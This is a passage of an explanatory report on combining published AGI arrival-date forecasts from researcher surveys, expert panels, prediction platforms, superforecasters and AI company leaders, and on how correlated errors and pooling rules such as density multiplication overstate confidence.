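# How Many Independent Sources Stand Behind a Pooled AGI Timeline

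## The four kinds of AGI forecast and what each one says

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research institute RAND, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Other writers set the bar higher or lower, and no single definition is generally accepted.

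Nobody has a proven method for predicting when AGI will arrive, but four kinds of people have published forecasts. AI researchers answer surveys or sit on expert panels. Users of forecasting platforms post probabilities or place bets. Superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events, have answered the AGI question in groups for several projects. The heads of AI companies give dates in interviews and essays. In this report, each published forecast is a source, and each of the four kinds is a source family. As of 2026, the families' central dates range from the late 2020s to 2050.

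### What a forecast of AGI contains

A useful forecast gives more than a single date. For example, the question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has been open on the forecasting platform Metaculus since August 2020. By August 2025, 1,741 people had answered it, each by spreading probability over future years, which produces an arrival distribution. Metaculus combines these into a community forecast, which is also an arrival distribution.

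The median of that community forecast was July 2032, so the forecasters as a group thought AGI was as likely to arrive before that month as after it. The quartiles were 28 November 2027 and December 2041, with a quarter of the probability before the first date and a quarter after the second. A tail probability is the chance that AGI arrives before some early date or after some late one. The forecast's 25% before 28 November 2027 and 1.4% after 2199 are both tail probabilities.

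The 80% interval is the span between the date with a 10% chance of arrival before it and the date with a 90% chance. Metaculus displays quartiles instead, so the interval takes some arithmetic. Seen from mid-August 2025, the lower quartile, median and upper quartile lay about 2.3, 6.9 and 16.3 years ahead. The distribution is lopsided, as forecasts of this sort nearly always are, because AGI cannot arrive earlier than tomorrow but can arrive very late. A common remedy is to work with the natural logarithm of the years until arrival and to assume that this logarithm follows a bell curve (a "lognormal" distribution). The standard deviation of the logarithm is the log spread, σ. The quartiles of a bell curve lie about 1.35 standard deviations apart, so

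σ ≈ (ln 16.3 − ln 2.3) / 1.35 ≈ 1.45.

The 10% and 90% points lie 1.28 standard deviations either side of the median. Dividing and multiplying the median wait of 6.9 years by e^(1.28 × 1.45), or about 6.4, gives an 80% interval from roughly September 2026 to 2070.

The lognormal shape is an approximation. It puts both quartiles a factor of about 2.7 from the median wait, but the real lower quartile was a third of the median and the upper quartile was 2.4 times the median. It fits the far tail surprisingly well, putting 1.3% after 2199, compared with the 1.4% that people gave.

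### Researcher surveys and expert panels

The longest-running survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the project invited around 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues to the 2023 round, paid participants and kept the invitation vague about the topic. About 15% replied, or 2,778 people. One bias it measured is that researchers who did their undergraduate studies in Asia replied less often than others and expected human-level AI sooner, which would make the survey's forecasts slightly too late.

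The central question is when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, which AI Impacts defines as AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents named the years by which HLMI's arrival would reach certain probabilities, and the rest gave the probability of its arrival by certain years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each person gave only three points, so the analyst has to fit a curve to them and then merge everyone's curves, and both steps require judgement. The 2023 arrival distribution merges 1,714 such curves and gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than the 2022 median.

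The 2047 estimate probably deserves little weight, because the answers depend so heavily on the wording. AI Impacts also asked when machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2116, 69 years later. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes this gap as hard to explain, since occupations are made up of tasks, and suggests that respondents may not have thought the questions through. Sarma and colleagues report that even when the definition stays the same, changing how the question is asked can shift the estimates by ten to fifteen years. AI Impacts itself advises readers to treat the numbers as rough.

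AI Impacts published the 2024 round in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with a subtitle that includes the words "sooner than we thought". Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the researchers gave their answers in December 2024. Their median date for AI solving an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution stands, the researchers' date was about 28 years too late. One such miss would suggest that their dates tend to be too late, but it would not establish how reliable their AGI date is. Sarma and colleagues and 80,000 Hours both still quote the 2023 round's HLMI date of 2047 in their 2026 reviews.

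A narrower sample gives much earlier dates. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, describes a survey in which half the respondents expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040. Epoch AI describes them as junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. These percentages count people, so the span from 2030 to 2040 is not the upper half of an 80% interval. Everyone in that 90% could think HLMI more likely than not by 2040 and still see a sizeable probability that it arrives as late as 2060.

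For expert panels the current figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts questions to AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, and it ran the panel's eighth wave between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Its AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks of the job. Running the system may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. (A footnote in the same post has a stiffer version, with top human performance as the mark to beat.)

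The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. The experts' median was 80%. It also asked what year this would happen, assuming it does. The experts' median was 2050, with quartiles at 2039 and 2065.

Removing the supposition by multiplying through by 80% leaves a 20% chance of agreed AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and pushes the unconditional median to around 2057. This date is approximate because medians of separate answers do not multiply exactly. The remaining 20% includes both the possibility that AGI never comes this century and the possibility that it comes but the panel cannot agree that it has.

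The LEAP quartiles are 26 years apart and the Metaculus quartiles only 14. But the LEAP panelists expect AGI later, and relative to that longer wait they are more certain of the date. The same calculation gives their forecast a log spread of about 0.8, compared with 1.45 for Metaculus.

### Forecasting platforms

The Metaculus community's forecast moved little between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. 80,000 Hours reports that in February 2026 nearly 2,000 forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, both about two years later than a year before. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* includes a copy of the question dated 15 March, with a median of September 2032. The median has moved far more since 2020, when it was about 50 years away.

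To count as AGI on this question, a single system must meet four conditions, including general robotic skill and passing a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to expose the machine. 80,000 Hours argues that this definition is too strict in some ways and too loose in others. Robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so a system that could do any remote job might still fail. But the conditions don't cover long projects or new scientific insight, so a system might meet them and still be unable to do most remote work. 80,000 Hours also suspects that the forecasters are unusually enthusiastic about AI.

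Manifold, a prediction market in which people bet play money, has a copy of the same question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. In April 2026 its expected year was 2036, but only 23 people had traded on it. In *AGI When?*, a busier Manifold market with about 1,100 traders, people bet on the year in which an AI will pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test. Its forecast was 2036 in March 2026 and 2046 two months later.

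A ten-year swing in two months is a reason for caution about any one reading. Comparing Manifold's date with the Metaculus median can also mislead, because Manifold displays a mean, and in a lopsided distribution a few very late dates pull the mean far past the median. The lognormal approximation to the August 2025 Metaculus forecast has its median in 2032 and its mean around 2045. A trader who fully agreed with the Metaculus forecast would therefore bet on a year more than a decade after its median, and would appear more sceptical.

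### Superforecasters

Superforecasters also sit on LEAP, and their answers in the eighth wave were close to the experts'. They gave the same 80% probability of agreed AGI before 2100, and a median of 2047 if it happens. Earlier superforecaster panels differed widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median forecast among 33 superforecasters was a 25% chance of AGI by 2048 under the Metaculus definition, according to 80,000 Hours. A year later Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters who follow AI closely, gave about 28% by 2030 under the same definition.

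The two groups use the same method and have similar forecasting skill, so something else must explain the gap of nearly two decades between their forecasts. One possible explanation is timing, because ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts and Samotsvety's own dates moved considerably earlier in that year. Another is who the forecasters were. The tournament forecasters knew little about AI, and some of their predictions about computing power have already been overtaken. 80,000 Hours notes that Samotsvety's members are more likely than most to already think AI is a big deal. Both groups earned their reputations on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and nobody knows whether that skill carries over to an unprecedented event decades away.

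### Company leaders

The heads of the leading AI companies give the earliest dates. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues counted leaders of frontier laboratories among the credible forecasters who place AGI one to four years away, or 2027 to 2030. 80,000 Hours put the company heads' forecasts at two to five years.

These forecasts are usually single dates, without a probability and often without a definition. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists several that have come due. Elon Musk predicted an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be writing 90% of code. The site grades all three as missed. Todd judges the same group much less harshly, finding that company leaders were only a little too optimistic over the 18 months to October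 2026, and that a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. The two verdicts are compatible because Todd considers how late a prediction came true, while a pass-or-fail grade at the deadline treats one that comes true four months late the same as one that never does.

AI company leaders see unreleased systems before anyone else. They also raise money on their predictions, and they are unlikely to have reached their posts without being hopeful about AI. When they give only a date, their forecast is hard to combine with others because it has no quartiles or log spread, so whoever adds it to a pool has to invent the width of its distribution.

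### The figures side by side

| Source | When | Definition of AGI | Median | Other points | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of 2,778 AI researchers | 2023 | Every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 | 10% by 2027 | Sarma and colleagues (median) |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Beats a 90th-percentile professional on 90% of non-physical tasks, at up to five times the cost | 2050, if panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 | Forecasting Research Institute |
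| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | As for LEAP experts | 2047, on the same condition | None | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Metaculus community | February 2026 | Four conditions, including robotics and a two-hour Turing test | 2033 | 25% by 2029 | 80,000 Hours |
| Manifold, "AGI When?" | May 2026 | Adversarial Turing test | None (mean 2046) | None | Manifold |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | As for Metaculus | None | 25% by 2048 | 80,000 Hours |
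| Samotsvety | 2023 | As for Metaculus | None | 28% by 2030 | 80,000 Hours |
| Company leaders | Early 2026 | Varies, often unstated | None (dates from 2027 to 2030) | None | Sarma and colleagues |

The medians in the table differ partly because forecasters use different definitions and partly because they disagree about the world. Sarma and colleagues stress that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different dates.

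Every row also predates the autumn of 2026, when some well-known forecasters moved their dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in November to an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. In August, the most bullish of them had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. This milestone, which differs from any in the table, is reached when a company would rather keep its automated researchers than its best human ones. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collected similar revisions from November, along with the views of many sceptics. A LEAP wave held today might well give earlier dates than the spring one.

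A government planner or a student choosing a career cannot act on eight rows at once and has no obvious reason to trust one over the rest, so the natural response is to merge them into a single distribution of arrival dates. 80,000 Hours do this informally, giving some weight to every group. People who merge forecasts hope that the groups have different faults, so that the company leaders' optimism and the researchers' slowness partly cancel. Agreement between the groups looks reassuring for the same reason. Sarma and colleagues call surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power independent approaches, and take their shared shift towards earlier dates as a stronger signal than any one of them could give.

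Both arguments work only if the sources err separately. Error correlation (ρ) measures how strongly two sources' errors move together. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated, 1 when they are identical, and negative when the sources tend to err in opposite directions. If two travellers set their watches by the same slow station clock, their watches will agree, but both travellers will miss the train. A third traveller who used the same clock would make them more confident without adding any information about the correct time.

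## Which pooling rules narrow the interval

Counting one forecast as two does harm under some pooling rules but not others. A simple test is to pool a forecast with a copy of itself published under another name. The copy adds no information, so the pooled interval should be the same width as the original.

A forecast with a median of 15 years from now and a log spread of 0.8 (about the same as the LEAP experts') has an 80% interval of 5.4 to 41.8 years.

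### Two copies of one forecast

A linear pool averages the sources' probabilities. The forecast above gives AGI a 31% chance of arriving within ten years, so the average of two copies is also 31%. The same is true for any other number of years, so the pooled distribution is identical to the original. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, call the linear pool the most popular pooling function. They use the term "unanimity preservation" to mean that when all sources agree completely, pooling returns their shared opinion.

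A geometric pool instead combines densities, the heights of the forecasters' probability curves at each date. With two equally weighted sources, it multiplies the two heights at each date, takes the square root, and rescales the result so that total probability is one. If the sources are copies of the same forecast, the square root of a height times itself is that height, so the pool again returns the forecast unchanged. With unequal weights, the pool raises each density to the power of its weight before multiplying, and copies still come back unchanged as long as the weights sum to one.

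A density product leaves out the square root. Where the original curve stood at half its peak height, the product stands at a quarter, and a tenth becomes a hundredth. The peak stays where it was and the sides fall in. If the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, the effect is easy to calculate, because under multiplication the quantities 1/σ² add up:

1/σ² = 1/0.8² + 1/0.8² = 3.125, so σ = 0.8/√2 ≈ 0.57.

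The 80% interval shrinks to between 7.3 and 31.0 years, about a third narrower than before, even though no information has been added. Ten copies would narrow it to between 10.8 and 20.7 years.

The inverse-variance rule does the same thing. Medical researchers use it in meta-analysis to combine several trials of one drug. It weights each estimate by one over its variance (the square of its standard deviation), and the variance of the combined estimate is one over the sum of those weights. With two copies of the forecast, the weights sum to 3.125 and the log spread is again 0.57.

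The geometric pool and the density product use the same formula with different total weights. For copies of this forecast, the total weight is one in the geometric pool and two in the product, and the pooled log spread is 0.8 divided by the square root of that weight. Choosing a total weight therefore means taking a position, knowingly or not, on how many independent sources there are.

Real sources give intervals of different widths, so the table also includes a pair with the log spreads of the August 2025 Metaculus forecast (1.45) and the LEAP experts' forecast (0.8). The two are weighted equally in rules that use weights.

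| Rule | Pooled log spread, sources at 0.8 and 0.8 | Pooled log spread, sources at 1.45 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.8 | 1.17 or more |
| Geometric pool, weights summing to one | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Density product or inverse-variance rule | 0.57 | 0.70 |

The product of the unequal pair is narrower than either source. The linear pool has no upper figure because it also widens as the sources' medians move apart. Its variance is the average of the sources' variances plus the variance between their central estimates, as the formula in Koliander and colleagues shows. Under the other rules, the width doesn't depend on how much the sources disagree. Two sources with log spreads of 0.8 have a geometric pool of 0.8 and a product of 0.57, even if their central estimates for AGI are five and fifty years away.

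### Why multiplication assumes separate evidence

There is a situation in which multiplying is exactly right. Suppose two forecasters start from the same prior, which is the arrival distribution they hold before looking at any evidence. Each then studies some evidence and updates by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior by a likelihood: a measure of how well each possible arrival date fits what the forecaster has seen. Leaving out the rescaling, the published forecasts are

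forecast 1 = prior × L₁ and forecast 2 = prior × L₂.

A person who had seen all the evidence would use prior × L₁ × L₂. Multiplying L₁ by L₂ is valid only if the forecasters' evidence is independent given the true date, meaning that once the date is known, one forecaster's evidence carries no information about the other's. If both have read the same benchmark results, L₁ and L₂ are the same likelihood, and the product squares it.

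Even with separate evidence, multiplying the published forecasts doesn't quite give the right answer. It gives prior² × L₁ × L₂, which counts the prior twice. Koliander and colleagues prove that the remedy is to divide by the prior once for each source after the first. For K sources,

pool ∝ (forecast 1 × forecast 2 × … × forecast K) / prior^(K−1).

The correction is easiest to understand when neither forecaster has any evidence and both publish the prior. Multiplying their two distributions squares the prior, which makes it narrower even though no evidence has been added. Dividing the product by the prior once gives the original prior back.

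As an example of the ordinary case, suppose the common prior had a median of 30 years and a log spread of 1.2, and each forecaster's evidence brought these down to 15 years and 0.8. The plain product then has a median of 15 years and a log spread of 0.57, while the corrected product has a median of 12.3 years and a log spread of 0.64. The corrected median is below the 15 years both forecasters gave because each of them moved from 30 to 15 on half of the evidence, and all of the evidence together justifies a bigger move.

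The correction fixes only the double counting of the prior. If the two forecasters had read the same evidence, the right pool would have been the forecast they both published, with a median of 15 years and a log spread of 0.8. The corrected product would still be too narrow and, in this example, too early.

The plain product, which leaves out the prior, has the same problem because it equals the corrected product with a flat prior, and whether a prior is flat depends on the scale. Multiplying densities over the logarithm of the waiting time gives a log spread of 0.57 and a median of 15 years. Multiplying densities over calendar years gives the same log spread but a median of 10.9 years. The linear and geometric pools give the same answer on both scales.

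Nobody can apply the correction exactly to AGI forecasts, because the forecasters don't publish their priors and many probably never formed explicit ones. Koliander and colleagues note that recovering the ideal combined forecast generally requires the priors, the likelihoods and the dependencies between sources, none of which appear in the published distributions.

The geometric pool suits shared evidence better than the product does. When two equally weighted forecasters update on a new result by the same likelihood L, each contributes √L to the geometric pool, so the result counts once instead of twice as it would in a product. Koliander and colleagues consider this property desirable when sources have the same data but different priors, which roughly describes people who forecast AGI from the same news.

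Engineers who track a moving object with several sensors use a version of the geometric pool called covariance intersection, which aims not to understate the variance of the combined estimate. They typically choose the weights that minimize the combined variance. This would work poorly for AGI dates because, with only one unknown quantity, it would give all the weight to the narrowest, most confident forecast.

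If two forecasters have separate evidence, averaging their forecasts with a linear or geometric pool discards some of that evidence and gives an interval that is too wide. Averaging two matching forecasts assumes that the second forecaster knew nothing the first did not, which is as strong an assumption as the one behind the product.

### The average opinion and the date itself

Adding respondents to a survey narrows the uncertainty in their average answer, which is easy to mistake for knowledge of the date. In the 2023 researcher survey, half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years ahead. According to Adamczewski, their mean probability of HLMI within 20 years was 34.7%. The middle 70% of individual answers ranged from 4% to 75%.

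The mean of so many answers is still precise. A range that wide suggests a standard deviation of around 30 percentage points. If half of the 1,714 people whose curves went into the survey's arrival distribution answered in this format, the mean is based on about 850 answers. Its standard error is then about 30/√850, or roughly one point, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 33% to 37%. Four times as many respondents would halve the interval's width.

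That interval describes how precisely the survey has measured researchers' average opinion. A million respondents might show that the average is exactly 34.7%, but the forecast would still be a 34.7% chance of HLMI within 20 years. Knowing more about the date would move that figure towards 0% or 100%, which measuring the average more precisely does not do.

The survey's published plots made the confusion easy. They showed the mean curve with a 95% bootstrap confidence interval, which analysts obtain by repeatedly drawing respondents at random from the sample, with repeats allowed, and recording how much the mean curve moves. Adamczewski points out that this band is "radically more narrow" than one containing 95% of the individual curves, which would cover almost the entire plot. The survey's analysts understood the difference, in Adamczewski's view, but some casual readers may not have.

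Adamczewski's reanalysis replaces the confidence band with shading for the middle half of the individual curves, which now include answers about automating every occupation as well as every task. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities of 1% to 60% for automation by 2048 and 25% to 100% for automation by 2103. This shading is much more informative than the band, but it also describes the respondents, showing how far they disagree. The uncertainty about the date lies in the shape of the pooled curve. The original mean curve for HLMI reaches 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110. Surveying more researchers would not narrow that gap unless their views differed from those of the existing respondents.

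The same distinction explains why the inverse-variance rule works for drug trials but not here. The variance of a trial's result comes largely from which patients happened to take part, and separate trials have separate patients, so these chance differences tend to cancel. Much of the log spread of an AGI forecast comes from things no source can know, such as whether a war will interrupt the supply of chips, or whether AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet. All the sources share these unknowns, so adding another source does not reduce the uncertainty they cause.

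### What published AGI aggregates do

The best-known aggregates don't multiply densities. The mean curve of the researcher surveys is a linear pool that weights each respondent equally, and adding respondents does not narrow it.

Adamczewski's preferred curve instead uses the median, which is the middle respondent's probability for each year. The median also passes the test of the two copies, but when people disagree it gives a more concentrated distribution than the mean, because it leaves out minority views. If three forecasters put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 1%, 5% and 60%, the mean is 22% and the median is 5%. For late dates, the median is higher than the mean because it leaves out the few who think AGI may never come.

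Adamczewski's median curve rises from 20% in 2048 to 80% in 2103, a span of 55 years, compared with 79 for the original mean curve for HLMI. It is narrower even though it includes the answers about occupations, whose mean curve does not reach 80% until 2843. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it mainly because it gives the same result whether one takes the median of the probabilities or of the years. The narrowing is limited. It comes from ignoring outlying opinions, and does not keep growing with the number of respondents as it would under multiplication.

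Platforms also use medians. Metaculus describes its community prediction as a median of users' forecasts, weighted towards recent ones. Multiplying the forecasts instead would make the interval too narrow. If each of the 1,741 people forecasting on its AGI question in August 2025 had held a forecast as wide as the community's, the product would have had a log spread of 0.035 and an 80% interval about seven months long, from spring to autumn 2032.

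Metaculus has also produced a "Metaculus Prediction", which does narrow the interval. It gave more weight to users with good track records and then extremised the result, pushing probabilities away from 50% to offset systematic human biases. One common way to extremise is to raise the odds to a power greater than one. For example, squaring the odds turns 10% into 1.2% and 90% into 98.8%. Doing this to the probability of arrival by each year pulls in both ends of the distribution. The AGI medians and quartiles quoted earlier come from the plain community forecast.

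Websites that merge forecasts from several platforms, such as the AGI Timelines Dashboard, also have to choose a pooling rule. Averaging the platforms' curves would preserve their width, while multiplying them would narrow the result.

The most explicit attempt to merge whole arrival distributions, a 2023 literature review by Epoch AI, is now mainly of historical interest. Epoch asked eight of its staff how much they trusted each of ten forecasts and weighted each forecast by the average answer. It split the forecasts into two groups and pooled each group by a different rule.

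Five of the forecasts came from explicit models. The one with the most weight (0.50) was Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which estimates when developers could afford as much computation as nature needed to produce intelligence. Epoch AI reasoned that the models rest on different assumptions and that each weight can stand for the probability that a model's assumptions are right, so it used a linear pool here. The pool kept nearly all of the models' disagreement, with a 10% point of 2032, a median of 2089 and a 90% point of 3022.

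The other five were judgements by people, including the personal forecasts of Cotra and Holden Karnofsky. Epoch AI used a weighted geometric mean of odds to combine them. This rule converts each source's probability of arrival by a given year into odds, takes the weighted geometric mean, and converts the result back into a probability. Epoch AI reasoned that the forecasters had already considered everything they knew, so the usual best practice for combining forecasts should apply.

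| Judgement forecast in Epoch AI's review | Weight | 10% point | Median | 90% point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 0.08 | 2029 | 2059 | 2148 |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 2025 | 2039 | 2193 |
| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 2024 | 2043 | 2104 |
| Cotra | 0.17 | 2026 | 2040 | 2077 |
| Karnofsky | 0.12 | 2024 | 2060 | 2241 |
| Pooled | | 2025 | 2045 | 2107 |

The weights sum to one, so if the sources had been identical, the pooled forecast would have matched them. As expected of an average, the pooled interval of 82 years is narrower than three of the five source intervals but slightly wider than Samotsvety's, which had the most weight. Multiplying five such forecasts together would probably have given a narrower interval than any of them.

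Averaging odds is more sensitive than averaging probabilities to forecasts near 0% or 100%. Adamczewski compares the pair of forecasts 1% and 10% with the pair 0.1% and 10%. The mean probability barely changes, from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds drops from about 3.2% to 1.0%. This sensitivity helps if the person who said 0.1% had good grounds, and hurts if they were overconfident. It made the method unusable in the researcher survey, because for almost every year some respondents' curves were practically at 0% or 100%, and a single zero makes the whole average zero. Geometric pools of densities have the same problem. If a company leader names one year and no range, that forecast, taken literally, gives every other year a probability of zero, and the pool would do the same regardless of the other forecasts.

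Epoch AI warned that its aggregates depended on the weights, and even more on the pooling rule. It also noted that the people making judgements may have used the models as inputs. If they did, any agreement between the models and the judgements would be weaker evidence than it looked.

### Agreement as confirmation

The published aggregates mostly avoid multiplication, so the narrowing tends to happen later, when readers combine the forecasts themselves. They see that the company leaders, the platforms and the researchers have all moved their dates earlier, and they become more confident with each group.

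Suppose this reader starts out thinking AGI is equally likely to arrive before or after 2035. The reader judges that a forecast of an earlier date is three times as likely to appear if AGI does come before 2035 as if it doesn't, so seeing one raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. A second forecast that agrees raises them to 9 to 1, or 90%, and a third to 27 to 1, or 96%. This is the density product applied to a single question, and it also assumes that the forecasts rest on separate evidence. If all three forecasters had drawn the same conclusion from the same announcement, the reader should have stopped at 75%.

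People rarely write such sums down, so the assumption is hard to notice. Sarma and colleagues do not quantify how much the shared shift towards earlier dates should count, and they caution that all the methods have significant limitations in common. Those shared limitations would keep the second and third forecasts from counting in full. Metaculus, explaining why crowds do well, similarly says that individual biases generally balance out, "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way".

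80,000 Hours handles the same shift more cautiously. It averages the groups informally, which amounts to a linear pool and keeps the interval wide. Its deliberately broad summary is that AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility and that many experts expect it to take much longer.

A reader who stayed at 75% regardless of what the later forecasters knew would make the opposite mistake. The second and third groups may have tested systems that the first never saw, or thought harder about the obstacles. If so, the right figure lies between 75% and 96%, depending on how strongly the groups' errors are correlated.

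## How correlation reduces the effective number of sources

A simple model of forecasting error gives the effective number of sources (n_eff) behind a group of correlated forecasts. This is the number of independent, equally precise sources that together would be as precise as the group.

### Shared error and private error

Suppose each source publishes a central estimate of the wait for AGI, and that on the logarithmic scale

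forecast = truth + shared error + private error.

The shared error is the same for every source and, for AGI, might come from a benchmark that everybody trusts too much. Each source also has a private error, unrelated to the errors of the rest. These errors add on the logarithmic scale, so they multiply the number of years. If AGI is really 20 years away, a shared error might lead every forecaster to halve the wait to 10 years. One forecaster's private error might then raise that by half, to 15 years, and another's might cut it by a fifth, to 8. Averaging more such forecasts would bring the pooled forecast closer to 10 years, but never to 20.

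Let σ² be the variance of each source's total error. If forecasters judge their own uncertainty correctly, σ is also the log spread of their arrival distributions. The shared error accounts for a fraction ρ of the variance, or ρσ², and the private error accounts for the remaining (1−ρ)σ². Two sources have only the shared error in common, so the covariance of their errors is ρσ². Dividing by σ² shows that ρ is also the correlation between their errors.

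Averaging n sources leaves the shared error untouched, because every source contributes the same amount of it. The private errors partly cancel, and their variance falls to one nth of what it was:

variance of the average = ρσ² + (1−ρ)σ²/n.

With n_eff independent sources the variance would be σ²/n_eff. Setting the two equal and solving gives

n_eff = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ).

If the errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the formula counts n sources as n. If they are identical (ρ = 1), it counts any number of sources as one, which is the correct result for a forecast pooled with its own copy.

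For example, if four sources each have a log spread of 0.8 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, each has a variance of 0.64, half of it shared. Averaging leaves the shared 0.32 unchanged and reduces the private 0.32 to 0.08, so the pooled variance is 0.40. Since 0.64/0.40 is 1.6, the four sources are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones. Their pooled log spread is 0.63, compared with 0.40 if they were independent.

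The effective number of sources also determines how much agreement should change a reader's confidence. In the earlier example, each independent forecast of an early date tripled the odds. With an error correlation of 0.5, three matching forecasts count as 1.5 independent ones. If the errors follow a bell curve, the odds become 3 to the power 1.5, or about 5.2 to 1. The reader should be 84% confident, compared with 75% after one forecast and 96% after three independent ones.

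Clemen and Winkler (1985) gave this result for expert advice in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. Broomell and Budescu (2009) describe the derivation in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*. Clemen and Winkler calculated how uncertain a decision maker remains after consulting a group of equally correlated experts, then solved for the number of independent experts that would leave the same uncertainty. They found that the upper limits on what dependent sources can provide "tend to be remarkably low".

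Robin Hogarth had reached an essentially equivalent formula in 1978 by asking how well a group's average opinion tracks the outcome. He concluded that a new expert who lowers the group's average correlation can be worth more than one chosen purely for accuracy. But his formula uses the correlation between the experts' opinions, which can differ greatly from the correlation between their errors. Two excellent weather forecasters give similar forecasts because both track the weather closely, even if their small errors are unrelated.

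### Why the hundredth source adds almost nothing

As the number of sources grows, the private errors average out and the variance approaches ρσ². When ρ is positive, n_eff therefore can't exceed 1/ρ.

| Number of sources | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 1.82 | 1.37 |
| 100 | 4.81 | 1.98 | 1.42 |
| Ceiling (1/ρ) | 5 | 2 | 1.43 |

At a correlation of 0.5, adding a second source raises the effective number from 1 to 1.33, while adding the hundredth raises it by 0.0002. The other 99 sources have already averaged away nearly all the private error, and the hundredth has the same shared error as the rest, so it can't offset that error however carefully its forecasters worked.

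Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, derive how quickly the benefit of adding sources shrinks. Going from k sources to k+1 reduces the variance of the average by σ²(1−ρ)/(k(k+1)). Whatever the correlation, this is 2/(k(k+1)) times the reduction from adding the second source. The eleventh source therefore reduces the variance by 1.8% as much as the second did.

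The ceiling is lowest when the sources are one source asked repeatedly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the formula to language models that rate the same items many times. For the most correlated model, ten ratings were equivalent to 1.116 independent ones, twenty would be equivalent to 1.123, and no number of ratings would exceed 1.130.

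Using different models helps, but not by much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven developers whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could raise that to only about 2.6. The first five judges alone were equivalent to 1.96. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. These were short classification tasks, not forecasts, but they show that unanimity can be weak evidence when judges' errors overlap.

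In *Question the Consensus of Experts*, Gaba suggests that the opinions of ten similar experts may hold as much information as those of two or three independent ones. The formula gives this result when the correlation is between about 0.26 and 0.44, which is not extreme.

Gaba also warns that the spread of similar experts' forecasts can badly understate the uncertainty. In the model, the shared error moves every forecast by the same amount, so the gaps between forecasts reflect only private error, and the variance among the sources is (1−ρ)σ² on average. With a hundred sources, a σ of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.5, the forecasts would have a standard deviation of about 0.57. A statistician who assumed they were independent would divide this by the square root of 100 and expect the average to be off by about 0.057. The average would actually be off by about 0.57, ten times as much. Raising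 ρ makes the forecasts cluster more tightly and the average less accurate.

Negative correlation raises the effective number of sources. Two sources with a correlation of −0.5 are worth four independent ones, because when one errs early the other tends to err late. The model of shared and private error can't produce this, since a variance can't be negative, but the formula still holds. Large groups have less room for negative correlation. If one source errs early and a second errs late, a third must err in the same direction as one of them, so the average correlation among n sources can't fall below −1/(n−1), which is about −0.01 for a hundred sources.

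### The geometry of a joint miss

Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) explained Clemen and Winkler's result geometrically in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, using Mahalanobis distance. This is the distance from a point to the centre of a cloud of points, relative to the cloud's spread in that direction.

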